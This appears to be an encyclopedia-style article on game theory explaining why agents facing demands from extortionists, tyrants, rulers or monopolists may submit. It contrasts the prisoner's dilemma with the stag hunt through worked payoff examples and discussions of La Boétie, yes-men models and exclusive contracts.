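# The prisoner's dilemma of submission: why giving in can pay each agent and leave all of them worse off

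## The prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt

In a prisoner's dilemma of submission, several people or organisations face a demand. Each does better by giving in, whatever the others do, but all of them would do better if all refused than if all gave in. The idea belongs to game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what other people choose. The underlying question of why many people obey a few who could not hold them all down is some centuries older than game theory.

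Suppose an extortionist demands a weekly payment from each of two shopkeepers and threatens to wreck the shop of anyone who refuses. Both shopkeepers know that he can wreck only one shop. If both pay, he wrecks neither. If only one pays, he wrecks the other's shop. If neither pays, he wrecks one of the two shops, and neither shopkeeper can tell in advance which.

Submission means complying with a demand, or showing deference, in order to avoid a punishment or win a reward. Here it means paying. Refusal means not complying. The demanding party is whoever makes the demand: an extortionist in this case, and in others a ruler, a prosecutor, a monopolist or a government. The shopkeepers are the agents, the ones who have to choose. Refusal counts as the cooperative move, because the agents cooperate with each other and against the demanding party. (A suspect who "cooperates with the police" is,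 in this vocabulary, submitting.)

The shopkeepers may be in a prisoner's dilemma, depending on how much the extortionist demands, what a shop is worth and what he does with the money. Under some conditions they are in a different game, the most important being the stag hunt, which calls for a different remedy.

### The prisoner's dilemma

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) gives the standard story, in which a prosecutor makes the same offer to two bank robbers in separate cells. If one confesses and the other stays silent, the confessor goes free and the other serves a long sentence. If both confess, both go to prison but get early parole. If both stay silent, the prosecutor has to settle for token sentences for possessing firearms. In this story, the prosecutor makes the demand, confessing is submission and staying silent is refusal.

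The table ranks each prisoner's outcomes from 4 (best) to 1 (worst). In each cell, the first payoff belongs to the prisoner who chooses the row.

| | Other stays silent | Other confesses |
|---|---|---|
| **Stay silent** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **Confess** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

Game theorists have a name for each payoff. The temptation, T, is the 4 an agent gets by defecting alone. The reward, R, is the 3 each agent gets when both cooperate. The punishment, P, is the 2 each gets when both defect. The sucker's payoff, S, is the 1 an agent gets by cooperating alone. Any two-person game of this form with T > R > P > S is a prisoner's dilemma. Only the order matters, so the game would still be a prisoner's dilemma if T were 400.

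If the other prisoner stays silent, confessing brings a prisoner 4 and silence brings 3. If the other confesses, confessing brings 2 and silence brings 1. Confession is a dominant strategy, meaning a choice that is best for an agent whatever the others do. The prisoner does not have to guess what the other will do, or even know how the other ranks the outcomes. Two prisoners who reason this way get 2 each, when they could have had 3 each by staying silent.

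Mutual confession is also the game's only Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no agent gains by changing alone. If one prisoner switches to silence, their payoff drops from 2 to 1. Mutual silence is not an equilibrium, because either prisoner can raise their payoff from 3 to 4 by confessing.

When game theorists call the equilibrium "worse for everyone", they mean that each agent prefers the outcome where all cooperate to the one where all defect. They don't add up the payoffs or weigh one prisoner's years against the other's. "Everyone" covers only the agents. The prosecutor benefits when both prisoners confess, and perhaps the bank does too. Joint refusal is good for those who refuse, but it may or may not be good for anyone else. The economist Thomas Schelling (1973) notes in *Hockey Helmets, Concealed Weapons, and Daylight Saving* that the people who need to organise a joint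 choice may be "racketeers enforcing a code of silence".

Both agents can end up submitting even if submitting is the dominant strategy for only one of them. Suppose the second agent prefers to refuse if the first refuses and to submit if the first submits. If she knows how the first agent ranks the outcomes, and knows that he will act on that ranking, she expects him to submit and so submits too. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows, both are then worse off than if both had refused.

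Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher usually get the credit for the prisoner's dilemma. In early 1950, while working at the RAND Corporation, an American military research institute, they had two colleagues play the game a hundred times in a row. Albert Tucker added the story about prisoners to explain the game to psychologists at Stanford.

### The stag hunt

The stag hunt takes its name from a passage in Rousseau's *Discourse on Inequality*, in which hunters can catch a deer only if each stays at his post, but a passing hare tempts them to leave. The philosopher Brian Skyrms (2024) writes the two games so that they differ only in the payoff for defecting against a cooperator, which is 4 in the prisoner's dilemma and 2 in the stag hunt.

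| | Other hunts stag | Other hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| **Hunt stag** | 3, 3 | 1, 2 |
| **Hunt hare** | 2, 1 | 2, 2 |

The reward for mutual cooperation is now larger than the temptation, and there is no dominant strategy. If the other hunter hunts stag, hunting stag is best (3 against 2). If the other hunts hare, hunting hare is best (2 against 1). So there are two Nash equilibria, and both hunters prefer the one in which they both hunt stag.

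Doubt about each other keeps the hunters from cooperating on the stag, and we can calculate how much doubt it takes. Suppose the payoffs are amounts, not just ranks, and p is the probability one hunter assigns to the other hunting stag. Hunting stag then has an expected payoff of 3p + 1(1 − p), or 1 + 2p, while hunting hare pays 2, so stag is the better bet whenever p is above one half.

For the prisoners, silence is again worth 1 + 2p, but confession is worth 4p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + 2p. Confession is therefore worth exactly 1 more at every value of p. Even a prisoner who is certain of the other's silence (p = 1) gains by confessing, so no amount of trust makes silence the better choice.

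This is why the remedies differ. Stag hunters who are stuck with hares have to change what they expect of one another. Schelling thought that communication might be enough, since once everybody expects the right choice nobody has a reason to make the wrong one. Prisoners need something that changes what they get: coercion, an enforceable contract, or some way to make each one's choice conditional on the other's. (Repeated play can do part of this work, by turning a prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt.)

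Even when cooperation requires only trust, that trust can be hard to achieve. *The Stag Hunt* (Skyrms, 2001) uses payoffs of 4 for a shared stag, 0 for hunting stag alone, and 3 for hunting hare regardless of what the other hunter does. To choose the stag, a hunter needs to be more than 75 per cent sure that the other will too. A hunter who treats the other's choice as a coin toss goes after the hare. Game theorists call the hare equilibrium risk-dominant when T + P is greater than R + S, and here the sums are 6 and 4.

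Talk also has its limits. Schweizer Monat's *Trust, Signals, and the Evolution of Cooperation*, an essay on how conventions evolve, describes populations whose members exchange a signal before they choose. In the stag hunt, the signal helps stag hunters recognize each other, and many more starting populations end up with everybody hunting stag. In the prisoner's dilemma, a defector who fakes the signal does better than the honest cooperators and can take over, at least until cooperators find a new signal. Some stag hunts have a milder form of this problem. If hares are easier to catch when the other hunter is chasing the stag, even a person who has decided to hunt hare gains from being believed when he promises to hunt stag, so his promise is weaker evidence of what he will do.

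The two games can look the same from outside. If every shop on a street pays, the shopkeepers could be in a prisoner's dilemma or in a stag hunt stuck at its worse equilibrium. The games differ in what a shopkeeper would do if he knew that all the others would refuse. If he would still pay, the game is a prisoner's dilemma.

### More than two agents

When there are more than two agents, some can cooperate while the rest defect. Schelling's extension of the prisoner's dilemma to this case uses a number, k, which is the size of the smallest group whose members gain by cooperating together even if everybody outside the group defects. For the two prisoners, k is 2.

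In an invented example, ten agents face a demand. Each agent that refuses lowers its own payoff by 3 and raises the payoff of each of the other nine by 1. If all submit, each gets 0.

| Number who refuse | Each refuser gets | Each submitter gets |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 4 |
| 5 | 1 | 5 |
| 6 | 2 | 6 |
| 10 | 6 | – |

Submitting is dominant because it always saves an agent 3, yet each of the ten agents gets 6 if all refuse. Four refusers only break even, so k is 5. A group of five refusers does better than it would under universal submission, though the five free riders do much better than the group. The group is not stable without some outside support, because any member who goes back to submitting gets 4 instead of 1 and reduces the payoff of the remaining four to 0.

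Schelling concluded from this that a cooperating group can be too large. If five agents bind themselves to refuse, the other five get 5 each as free riders but would get 6 each if they all joined, so they have a reason to organise a second group. If six bind themselves, the remaining four already get 6 each as free riders, so they would gain nothing by joining.

It also matters how k changes as the population grows, and Schelling contrasts a lighthouse with a whaling quota. Shipowners who want a lighthouse need enough subscribers to spread the cost, however many others use the light without paying. Whalers who limit their catch gain nothing if enough outsiders hunt without limit, so the quota's success depends on how many stay out. Similarly, some demanding parties lose their power once a fixed number of agents refuse, and others keep it as long as a fixed number submit. An agent thinking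 of joining a refusal would want to know which kind it faces.

A many-person stag hunt arises when refusing becomes more attractive as more agents refuse, until it beats submitting. In a modified version of the example, each other refuser is worth 1 to an agent who submits and 2 to an agent who refuses, and refusing costs 5. On a street of ten, an agent who expects the other nine to refuse gets 13 by refusing and 9 by submitting, so universal refusal sustains itself. Universal submission does too, since a lone refuser gets −5 rather than 0. On a street of five, an agent who expects the other four to refuse gets 3 by refusing and 4 by submitting. Submission is now dominant, although all five would get 3 by refusing together and 0 by submitting together, so the stag hunt has become a prisoner's dilemma. On a street of three, even joint refusal brings each agent −1, so they have no reason to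 organise it. Schelling called the many-person prisoner's dilemma a "truncated dual equilibrium", a stag hunt without enough people in it. He added that this holds only in some cases, including those where the number of refusers matters rather than their proportion.

Extra people make cooperation easier when only some of them are needed, but harder when everyone is. David Hume remarked in the eighteenth century that two neighbours can agree to drain a meadow but a thousand cannot. Skyrms explains that if everyone has to take part, each must trust all the rest at once. Suppose, in the hunt where a hunter needs to be 75 per cent sure of the others, that the stag escapes if anybody leaves his post and each hunter is 90 per cent sure of every other, independently. In a party of three, the chance that both companions stay is 81 per cent, so the hunt goes ahead. In a party of four, the chance that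 all three companions stay is 73 per cent, so the hunters go after hares instead.

### La Boétie's tyrant

In *Discourse on Voluntary Servitude*, the French magistrate Étienne de La Boétie (1942, English translation by Harry Kurz) asked how a million people come to serve one man who "has no other power than the power they give him". Kurz dates the essay to 1548, when La Boétie was about eighteen. Liberty Fund's *Étienne de la Boétie, “The Discourse of Voluntary Servitude”* dates it to 1552 or 1553 and notes that scholars still argue over how much La Boétie's friend Montaigne influenced it.

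La Boétie argues that a tyrant has two eyes and two hands like anybody else, and that the people themselves supply the eyes that spy on them and the arms that beat them. Nobody needs to attack him, because he falls as soon as they stop supporting him: "Resolve to serve no more, and you are at once freed." The more people yield to tyrants, "by that much do they become mightier and more formidable". This is an early description of a spillover, the harm that one agent's submission does to every agent, here by strengthening the demanding party.

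Taken literally, La Boétie's argument fits neither game. He insists that people need only wish for liberty to have it, and if that were true of each subject, each would stop obeying. It may be true of a whole people acting at once, but if one peasant stops paying while his neighbours carry on, soldiers will come for him. La Boétie mostly addresses the people as if they were a single person, which leaves out the problem of coordination. He also names custom as the first reason for servitude, because people born into it do not miss a liberty they never knew. Neither game covers this, since both assume that the agents prefer joint refusal.

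Other passages suggest a stag hunt. Under the Ottoman sultan, he writes, the lovers of liberty achieve nothing however numerous they are, because "they are not known to one another". They would refuse if they could see that others would. The remark about borrowed arms also suggests a stag hunt. If the soldiers are themselves subjects, a tyrant whom everybody deserts has nobody to send after anyone who refuses and nothing to pay anyone who stays. Universal refusal would then be an equilibrium, as universal service is.

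La Boétie's account of what he calls the secret of domination is harder to classify. Five or six men have the tyrant's ear, six hundred profit under them, six thousand under those, and so on until millions are tied to him. Submission brings these people a private gain, as it would in a prisoner's dilemma. But if the favourites do better under tyranny than they would in freedom, joint refusal would leave them worse off, and the situation is an ordinary conflict of interest. La Boétie denies that they do better, saying that they live in fear and that few of them keep their fortunes. If he is right, they too would gain from a general refusal, though each has reason to go on taking the tyrant's pay while enough others keep him in power. Since the pay stops when he loses power, this is still a stag hunt, but one in which many people's wages make the bad equilibrium harder to leave.

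In a true prisoner's dilemma, the party making the demand must be able to make submission the better choice for one agent even when everyone else refuses. Tucker's prosecutor can do this, because even if one prisoner stays silent, the prosecutor can still offer to drop the firearms charge against the other in return for a confession. La Boétie's tyrant cannot do this once everyone else has deserted him. The extortionist on the shopkeepers' street falls between the two, since he can use his crowbar without anyone's help, but against only one shop.

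## How submission becomes a prisoner's dilemma

An extortionist who can wreck only one shop can put two shopkeepers in a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt, depending on how much he demands. If he demands little enough, both are better off paying. If he demands too much, neither will pay, whatever the other does.

### A threat against two agents

The extortionist demands a payment t, for tribute, from each of the two shopkeepers. A shopkeeper whose shop he wrecks loses L. If both refuse, he wrecks one of their shops at random, so each expects to lose L/2. Each submission also imposes a spillover cost e on every shopkeeper, including the one who submits. For example, the extortionist might spend the money on a lookout, or learn that the street pays and demand more next year.

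| | Each such agent gets | With L = 10, t = 2, e = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Submits alone | −t − e | −4 |
| Both refuse | −L/2 | −5 |
| Both submit | −t − 2e | −6 |
| Refuses alone | −L − e | −12 |

In the example, a shopkeeper who expects the other to refuse loses 4 by paying and 5 by refusing. If he expects the other to pay, he loses 6 by paying and 12 by refusing. The game is a prisoner's dilemma because paying is each shopkeeper's dominant strategy, yet each loses 6 when both pay and only 5 when both refuse.

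Paying saves a shopkeeper 6 if his neighbour pays, but only 1 if his neighbour refuses. Most of the pressure on him therefore comes from the fear of being the only one to refuse. But the saving of 1 makes the game a prisoner's dilemma, because without it a shopkeeper who trusted his neighbour to refuse would refuse too.

Now keep L at 10 and e at 2 and vary the tribute. Three comparisons settle which game the shopkeepers are in:

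- Both prefer joint refusal to joint submission if t is more than L/2 − 2e, which is 1.
- If the other refuses, paying is better as long as t is less than L/2 − e, which is 3.
- If the other pays, paying is better as long as t is less than L − e, which is 8.

| Tribute | Situation |
|---|---|
| Below 1 | Submission is dominant, and both prefer joint submission to joint refusal |
| 1 to 3 | Prisoner's dilemma |
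| 3 to 8 | Stag hunt |
| Above 8 | Refusal is dominant |

When the extortionist demands less than 1, the shopkeepers have no collective problem. At a demand of 0.5, for example, joint submission costs each of them 4.5 and joint refusal costs 5, so they have no reason to organise a refusal.

When the tribute t is between 3 and 8, a shopkeeper should refuse only if he thinks the probability that the other will refuse is above (8 − t)/5. For a tribute of 4, he has to be more than 80 per cent sure that the other will refuse, and for a tribute of 7, more than 20 per cent sure. Below 3, the required probability is greater than 1, so he does better to submit however much he trusts the other.

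A larger demand is therefore easier to resist. If the extortionist asks for slightly less than 3, both shopkeepers pay regardless of what each expects the other to do, and he collects nearly 6. If he asks for 7, he collects 14 provided that each shopkeeper thinks the other is at least 80 per cent likely to pay. If they come to trust each other a little more, so that both estimates fall below 80 per cent, he gets nothing.

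These figures assume that an even chance of losing 10 is as bad as a certain loss of 5. Most shopkeepers would probably pay more than 5 to avoid an even chance of losing their shop. If that risk is as bad as a certain loss of 7, the prisoner's dilemma runs from 3 to 5 instead of 1 to 3. Fear of ruin raises the sum that the extortionist can count on, but the range stays the same width.

### Why the threat is not enough

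The prisoner's dilemma band is as wide as the spillover, e. If e is 0, the lines at L/2 − 2e and L/2 − e meet at 5 and the prisoner's dilemma vanishes. Then, below 5, both shopkeepers pay and are better off than if both had refused. Between 5 and 10, they are in a stag hunt.

Without spillover, a shopkeeper who pays loses t whatever his neighbour does. So if paying alone is better for him than joint refusal, which gives him an even chance of losing his shop, then joint submission is also better for him than joint refusal. The same is true for his neighbour.

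The same point follows from the definition of the game. A prisoner's dilemma needs T > R > P, and T > P means that an agent who submits is worse off when the other submits too. The threat to wreck a shop does not have this effect. One shopkeeper's payment does harm a neighbour who refuses, since it turns an even chance of losing the shop into a certainty, but this lowers only S, the payoff for refusing alone. Without a spillover, even a very frightening threat can produce nothing worse than a stag hunt.

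Anyone who calls a case of submission a prisoner's dilemma should therefore be able to show how one agent's payment harms another agent who also pays. There is no such harm if the extortionist spends the money on drink and learns nothing from being paid. La Boétie's subjects do harm each other in this way, because their service strengthens the tyrant.

The spillover can also be too large, because the submitter bears a share of it. With L at 10 and e at 5, a shopkeeper who pays alone loses the tribute plus 5, while refusing would leave him with an expected loss of 5. No tribute is then worth paying if the neighbour refuses. For positive tributes, the band is widest when e is a quarter of L, which is 2.5 here, and it then covers every tribute from 0 to 2.5.

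The result holds even if the spillover falls only on the other agent. The prisoner's dilemma then runs from L/2 − e to L/2 (3 to 5 in the example), a range that is still e wide.

### Ten agents and one punishment

With more agents, the extortionist has to frighten more people with his single punishment. Suppose there are ten shopkeepers, he can inflict a loss of 100 on only one refuser, and each submission makes every shopkeeper lose 1.

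If all ten refuse, each has a one in ten chance of losing 100, an expected loss of 10. If all ten submit, each loses the tribute t and ten spillovers of 1, or t + 10, so everyone is better off if all refuse at any positive tribute. If the nine others refuse, a shopkeeper who pays loses t + 1, so paying is better than refusing when t is below 9. If the nine others pay, a shopkeeper who refuses loses 100 and nine spillovers, or 109, while one who pays loses t + 10, so paying is better when t is below 99. The shopkeepers are in a prisoner's dilemma for tributes between 0 and 9 and in a stag hunt for tributes between 9 and 99.

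The table lists how much the extortionist collects if every shopkeeper pays, and how many shopkeepers must refuse for refusing to be each refuser's best choice.

| Tribute | Refusers needed | Total tribute if all submit |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | No number is enough | 80 |
| 10 | 10 | 100 |
| 20 | 5 | 200 |
| 50 | 2 | 500 |
| 98 | 2 | 980 |

The threat of a single punishment that would destroy 100 can thus bring in 980. The extortionist can threaten ten shopkeepers with the same crowbar because he never has to use it if they all pay. Each shopkeeper compares the tribute with what would happen if he alone refused, in which case he would certainly be punished.

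He cannot collect that much from a prisoner's dilemma, though. With N agents, the game is a prisoner's dilemma only if the tribute is below L/N − e, so the N payments always total less than L. At a tribute of 8, he collects 80. Including spillovers, each shopkeeper loses 18, for a total of 180, which does exceed 100. To collect more than he could destroy, he has to rely on the shopkeepers' distrust of one another.

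Large demands are easier to resist. At a tribute of 50, two shopkeepers who trust each other can refuse, because each then expects to lose 50 to the extortionist and would lose 51 by paying (the tribute plus the spillover from the payment). A third who joins them has a one in three chance of punishment and does better still, and each further refuser lowers the risk again. At a tribute of 8, refusal doesn't spread this way. Seven refusers would each lose 17.3, slightly less than the 18 each loses when everyone submits, so Schelling's k is 7. But any one of the seven could lose only 12 by going back to paying.

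The dilemma also disappears when there are too many shops. If the extortionist can still inflict only one loss of 100 and the street grows to a hundred shops, L/N − e falls to 0, and no positive tribute produces a prisoner's dilemma. If a demanding party's power to punish stays fixed while the population grows, the game therefore eventually becomes a stag hunt. La Boétie's example of one man and his million subjects fits this pattern.

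### Competition for favour

A party with no power to punish can still get others to submit if it has something to give. Suppose two courtiers want the same office, which is worth 10 to each of them. The ruler gives it to the one who shows more deference, and if they tie, each has an even chance. Showing deference reduces a courtier's payoff by 3, because it takes time, hurts their dignity or requires insincere praise.

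| | Other refuses | Other defers |
|---|---|---|
| **Refuse** | 5, 5 | 0, 7 |
| **Defer** | 7, 0 | 2, 2 |

Deferring raises a courtier's expected share of the office by 5 whatever the other does, from 5 to 10 if the other refuses and from 0 to 5 if the other defers. The courtier loses 3 by deferring, so the net gain over refusing is always 2. Both therefore defer and end up with 2 each, when they would have had 5 each if both had refused.

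The two courtiers are in a prisoner's dilemma whenever the cost of deference, c, is less than half the prize, V. If c is more than V/2, refusal is dominant. No value of c produces a stag hunt, because a courtier's best choice never depends on what he expects the other to do. The example also needs no separate spillover, because one courtier's deference already takes 5 from the other, whether or not the other defers too.

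The dilemma depends on the ruler filling the office even if neither courtier defers. If he would leave it vacant instead, each courtier gets 0 if both refuse and 2 if both defer, so they are better off competing. Competing leaves them worse off when the prize would have gone to one of them anyway, as a promotion or a government contract often would. The party awarding the prize then gets their deference without giving anything extra in return.

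The courtiers do worse if they can choose how much to spend on deference, rather than just whether to defer, and the one who spends more wins. They cannot both settle on one amount, because either could win outright by spending slightly more, or do better by dropping out if the amount is near the value of the office. In equilibrium, each spends a random amount between 0 and 10, with all amounts equally likely. A courtier who spends x then wins 10 with probability x/10, so the expected gain is 10 × x/10 − x, which is 0 for every x. On average they spend 10 in total, the whole value of the office. Provincial officials who vied for promotion in China's Great Leap Forward may have been in a similar escalating contest.

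In a larger court, deference can leave everyone worse off without the game strictly being a prisoner's dilemma. With ten courtiers, an office worth 10, and a loss of 3 from deferring, each would have an expected payoff of 1 if nobody deferred. Three of them will defer, since a one-third chance at the office is worth slightly more than 3 and a one-quarter chance is worth less. Those three have an expected payoff of 1/3 each and the other seven get nothing, so all ten are worse off than if nobody had deferred. The seven are right to hold back, given what the three are doing. Deferring is dominant for all ten only if the loss from it is less than 1.

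### Rat races and yes-men

The oldest of several economic models of such contests inside firms comes from *The Economics of Caste and of the Rat Race* (Akerlof, 1976). In this model, workers choose how fast to work on an assembly line, and employers, who cannot observe ability, treat speed as a sign of it. An able worker who slowed to a comfortable pace would end up among less able workers on lower pay. So able workers work faster than they would if employers could observe their ability.

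In large law firms, the sign is the number of hours an associate bills. Landers, Rebitzer and Taylor (1996) argue in *Rat Race Redux* that because partners share the firm's income, each wants new partners who have a taste for hard work. The firm uses billable hours as evidence of that taste when deciding whom to promote, so associates work inefficiently long hours. The paper supports this with evidence from two large firms.

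In both models, as at court, what one person gains in rank another loses. But Akerlof's workers and the law firm's associates differ from one another, and the employer learns something useful from their competition. The two courtiers are identical, so their deference doesn't help the ruler choose between them. The associates' extra hours also produce some work for clients, so someone else gains part of what the associates lose.

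In *A Theory of "Yes Men"* (1993), Prendergast asks why workers would agree with a boss who would rather have the truth. The economist Robin Hanson explains the model plainly in *Why Yes Men*. A boss wants to estimate some number, such as the best value for a design parameter. A worker can get a fairly accurate estimate by working hard, and the boss has a rougher estimate of her own. If nobody will ever find out the true number, she can only tell whether the worker made an effort by comparing his estimate with hers, so she pays him according to how close they are. A worker who can find out what she thinks will then put his effort into doing that instead of estimating the number.

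According to Prendergast, firms may give up incentive pay altogether to keep their workers honest, and the wish to conform is likely to make decision-making more centralised. With one boss and one worker there is no prisoner's dilemma, because the worker has no fellow agent to join in refusing. But the model helps explain why the favour contest has a prize, by showing how a superior can end up paying for deference that she does not want.

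Hanson doubts that Prendergast's model describes real bosses. In the model, a boss who announced her opinion in advance would lose her only means of rewarding effort, so she ought to hide it until the last moment. But real bosses with yes-men usually make their opinions plain. Hanson suggests that a boss may do this because her own boss will judge her by whether her subordinates agree with her, or because she wants to show that she has their full cooperation. If either explanation is right, she wants deference, and is closer to the ruler with an office to fill than to Prendergast's boss, who wants the truth.

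In Nyman and Cummins's *Yes-Men in Tournaments*, employees compete for promotion and have private information about an investment decision. Competition can make their decisions agree too much with the supervisor's preconceptions when the supervisor's prior opinion is strong and little information arrives afterwards. Nyman and Cummins focus on the harm to the firm. The employees' agreement would also be a prisoner's dilemma if each of them lost something by agreeing, since only one can get the promotion however much they all agree.

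Paying for performance may not inevitably produce conformity. In *"Yes Men," Integrity, and the Optimal Design of Incentive Contracts*, Ewerhart and Schmitz reply to Prendergast that a firm can write "integrity contracts," under which the worker both makes the effort and reports truthfully. But a superior who enjoys deference has no reason to offer one.

### Dividing the agents

The extortionist can change the game the shopkeepers are in. Posner, Spier and Vermeule (2010) argue in *Divide and Conquer* that the old maxim covers several mechanisms, which they classify by the game the agents are in, such as a stag hunt or an indefinitely repeated prisoner's dilemma. In both games the agents might cooperate, and an outsider who would suffer if they did tries to prevent it by methods such as sabotaging communication, paying bribes and imposing penalties.

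The classification does not include a prisoner's dilemma that the agents face only once, which makes sense because such agents defect without outside pressure. Repetition can give them a reason not to defect, which the outside party would then have to overcome.

We can try each of the three methods on the two shopkeepers. Suppose the tribute is 4, while L is still 10 and e is still 2. Joint refusal costs each shopkeeper 5, paying alone costs 6 and joint submission costs 8. This is a stag hunt in which refusing is the better choice for each shopkeeper only if they are more than 80 per cent sure that the other will refuse.

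Sabotage leaves all these costs unchanged and targets the 80 per cent by weakening the shopkeepers' trust in each other. The extortionist might keep them from meeting, or tell each of them that the other has already paid. At a tribute of 2, sabotage would gain him nothing, because they would pay even if they trusted each other completely.

If the extortionist can inflict a loss of 14 instead of 10, joint refusal costs each shopkeeper 7. Paying alone still costs 6, so each shopkeeper now does better to pay even if the other refuses, and the stag hunt becomes a prisoner's dilemma.

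A bribe can have the same effect. Suppose he offers to refund 2 to any shopkeeper who pays while the other refuses. Paying alone now costs a shopkeeper 4, less than the 5 each still loses if both refuse, so both pay. Since neither pays alone, he never has to give the refund, which is partly why selective offers are so attractive to someone making demands.

Whether the agents deserve sympathy depends on who they are. Posner and colleagues apply their framework to imperialism and labour law, but also to antitrust, where the agents may be firms that have agreed to fix prices. They discuss when dividing people benefits society as a whole, and how to stop it.

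Some divisions succeed without either of these two games. *First They Came for the Others* (Che, Huang and Lim, 2026) models a bystander who stays out of a neighbour's fight because she cannot tell whether the attacker will come for her next.

### Dilemmas that are really stag hunts

Some scholars think that people use the prisoner's dilemma far too readily. McAdams (2008), in *Beyond the Prisoner's Dilemma*, searched a database of law reviews and found 3,051 documents that mention the prisoner's dilemma. Only 121 mention the stag hunt or its other name, the assurance game. McAdams accepts the analysis of the prisoner's dilemma itself but objects that legal scholars force other situations into it.

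A bank run is like a stag hunt, although several law articles call it a classic prisoner's dilemma. They suppose that each depositor does better by getting to the bank before the others. But withdrawing money takes some trouble, so a depositor wants to do it only if she thinks enough others will. There are therefore two equilibria, one with a run and one without, and most of the time, most banks are in the one without.

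People often get the story of the two prisoners wrong. McAdams cites a judge and several law professors who say that both prisoners go free if both keep silent. Suppose they do, and that a lone confessor serves 1 year, a lone holdout 12, and two confessors 7 each. A prisoner who expects the other to keep silent then does best by keeping silent too, and the game is a stag hunt rather than a prisoner's dilemma.

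McAdams thinks that letting a lone confessor off completely would rarely repair the dilemma, because going free after a confession is worse than going free without one. A confessor gets a reputation as a snitch and may have to give up a profitable crime, such as a price-fixing scheme. To set up a true dilemma, the prosecutor needs proof of some lesser offence, so that both prisoners are punished even if both stay silent. McAdams cites the legal scholar Christopher Leslie for the view that in most criminal antitrust cases the authorities have no such proof.

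The extortionist's crowbar plays the same role as that lesser offence, because each shopkeeper loses L/2 even when they all refuse. A ruler with an office to give away does not need to hurt anyone, because he can offer a lone deserter more than each courtier has when none of them deserts.

McAdams makes a more general argument by counting games. Two players with two choices each can rank their outcomes in ways that make 78 distinct games. Four of these are the prisoner's dilemma or close variants of it, and eleven are versions of the stag hunt or of two other coordination games. If payoffs were random, the coordination games would turn up almost three times as often, though McAdams admits that we do not know whether they are. He also notes that a slight fall in the temptation can turn a prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt.

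The threat model gives the objection some further support. With two agents, the stag hunt covers a range of tributes L/2 wide, which is 5 in the example. The prisoner's dilemma covers a range of 2, and its range is always narrower than the stag hunt's because it exists only if the spillover is smaller than L/2. With ten agents, the range is 90 for the stag hunt and 9 for the prisoner's dilemma.

But the extortionist chooses the demand, and if he knows the agents and wants to be sure of his money, he will ask for 2.9 rather than 3.1. So we might expect to find more real dilemmas among deliberate demands than the width of the bands suggests, and fewer where the demanding party is greedy or has misjudged the agents. The objection has even less force against the contest for favour, which contains no stag hunt when there are two contestants.

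Even agents who have found a way to sustain cooperation, such as repeated play, may disagree about what counts as cooperating. McAdams borrows an example from the political scientists Geoffrey Garrett and Barry Weingast, in which each side can defect or can cooperate according to one of two plans. If the sides follow different plans, each gets no more than if both had defected, and each may think the other has cheated. For example, one shopkeeper might think refusal means paying nothing, while another thinks it is enough to pay half, late and with complaints.

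Which game the agents are in affects more than the choice of remedy. The payoffs alone determine what self-interested people will do in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, but not in a stag hunt, where McAdams argues that history and culture can decide which equilibrium people reach. For example, two streets might face the same extortionist, demanding the same tribute with the same threats. If people on one street remember a year when everybody refused and got away with it, they may refuse again while people on the other go on paying.

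## Offers that set agents against each other

An extortionist who promises a refund to any shopkeeper who pays alone never has to give one, because nobody ends up paying alone. The same kind of offer can work without threats. Economists have analyzed its use by a monopolist trying to keep a rival out of the market, and by developers and firms seeking votes.

### Exclusive contracts

Some sellers ask their customers to promise to buy from nobody else. Rasmusen, Ramseyer and Wiley (1991), in *Naked Exclusion*, asked how a monopolist could profit from such promises when their only purpose is to shut out a rival.

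In their example, a monopolist has 100 customers, and a rival must be able to serve at least 15 of them to keep its costs low enough to enter the market. If the rival enters, competition lowers the price for customers who have not signed with the monopolist, while those who have signed keep paying the monopoly price. The monopolist needs only 86 signatures to keep the rival out, because the rival cannot survive on the remaining 14 customers. Signing is submission here, and its spillover is that each signature leaves the rival with fewer potential customers. If the rival stays out, everyone pays the monopoly price.

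Lawyers and economists of the Chicago School, who were sceptical of much antitrust law, thought no monopolist would find this worthwhile. Aaron Director and Edward Levi made the argument in 1956, and Richard Posner and Robert Bork took it up in the 1970s. A monopoly price costs a customer more than it earns the monopolist, because the customer also buys less and nobody gains from the lost purchases. If each customer loses 14 from the monopoly price and the monopolist earns 10 from each, customers will want 14 for a signature that is worth only 10 to the monopolist. Posner and Bork concluded that the law should ignore such contracts.

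Rasmusen and colleagues accept this argument for a market where a rival could stay in business with a single customer. A customer who refuses to sign in that market gets the lower price whatever the others do, so he can hold out for a payment of 14. But if the rival needs 15 customers and 86 others are going to sign, a customer will pay the monopoly price whether he signs or not. Signing costs him nothing, so he will do it for a token payment.

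When the monopolist makes all the offers at once, there are two equilibria of this kind, one in which everybody signs and one in which nobody does. The customers are in a many-person stag hunt. Signing is not a dominant strategy, because a customer who signs when nobody else does gives up 14.

The smaller the payment for signing, the more the customers must distrust each other for the monopolist's offer to work. Suppose the payment is 1. A customer who signs gets 1 but is certain to lose 14, while a customer who refuses loses 14 only if the rival stays out. Refusing is therefore better if he thinks that, when he refuses, the rival has more than a 1 in 14 chance of entering (about 7 per cent). A payment this small works only on customers who are almost certain that the others will sign. If the payment is 9, which the monopolist can still afford to give all 100 customers, a customer must be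 more than 64 per cent sure that the rival will enter before he refuses.

Rasmusen and colleagues suggest several reasons why customers might expect each other to sign. The monopolist can set short deadlines that leave no time to talk. Customers may see staying with their present seller as the obvious choice. They may also reason that the monopolist would not bother making the offer unless it was going to work. But Rasmusen and colleagues add that exclusion is unlikely if customers can easily communicate, as we would expect in a stag hunt.

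### Paying some customers and not others

The 1991 paper also claimed that the monopolist could sometimes exclude the rival without relying on distrust. Suppose that each customer's loss is 11 instead of 14. Paying 86 customers in full would cost 946, less than the 1,000 the monopolist earns from all 100 customers by keeping the rival out. The paper argued that because the monopolist could afford this, every customer expects exclusion to succeed, so the monopolist can get the signatures for nothing.

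In 2000, Ilya Segal and Michael Whinston published a correction that depends on whether the monopolist can offer different terms to different customers, as the plan of paying 86 of them requires. If it has to offer all 100 the same terms, full compensation costs 1,100 and it loses money. This is true whatever the numbers, because a customer's loss is always larger than the monopolist's profit from that customer. With equal offers, the monopolist can therefore succeed only if the customers fail to coordinate.

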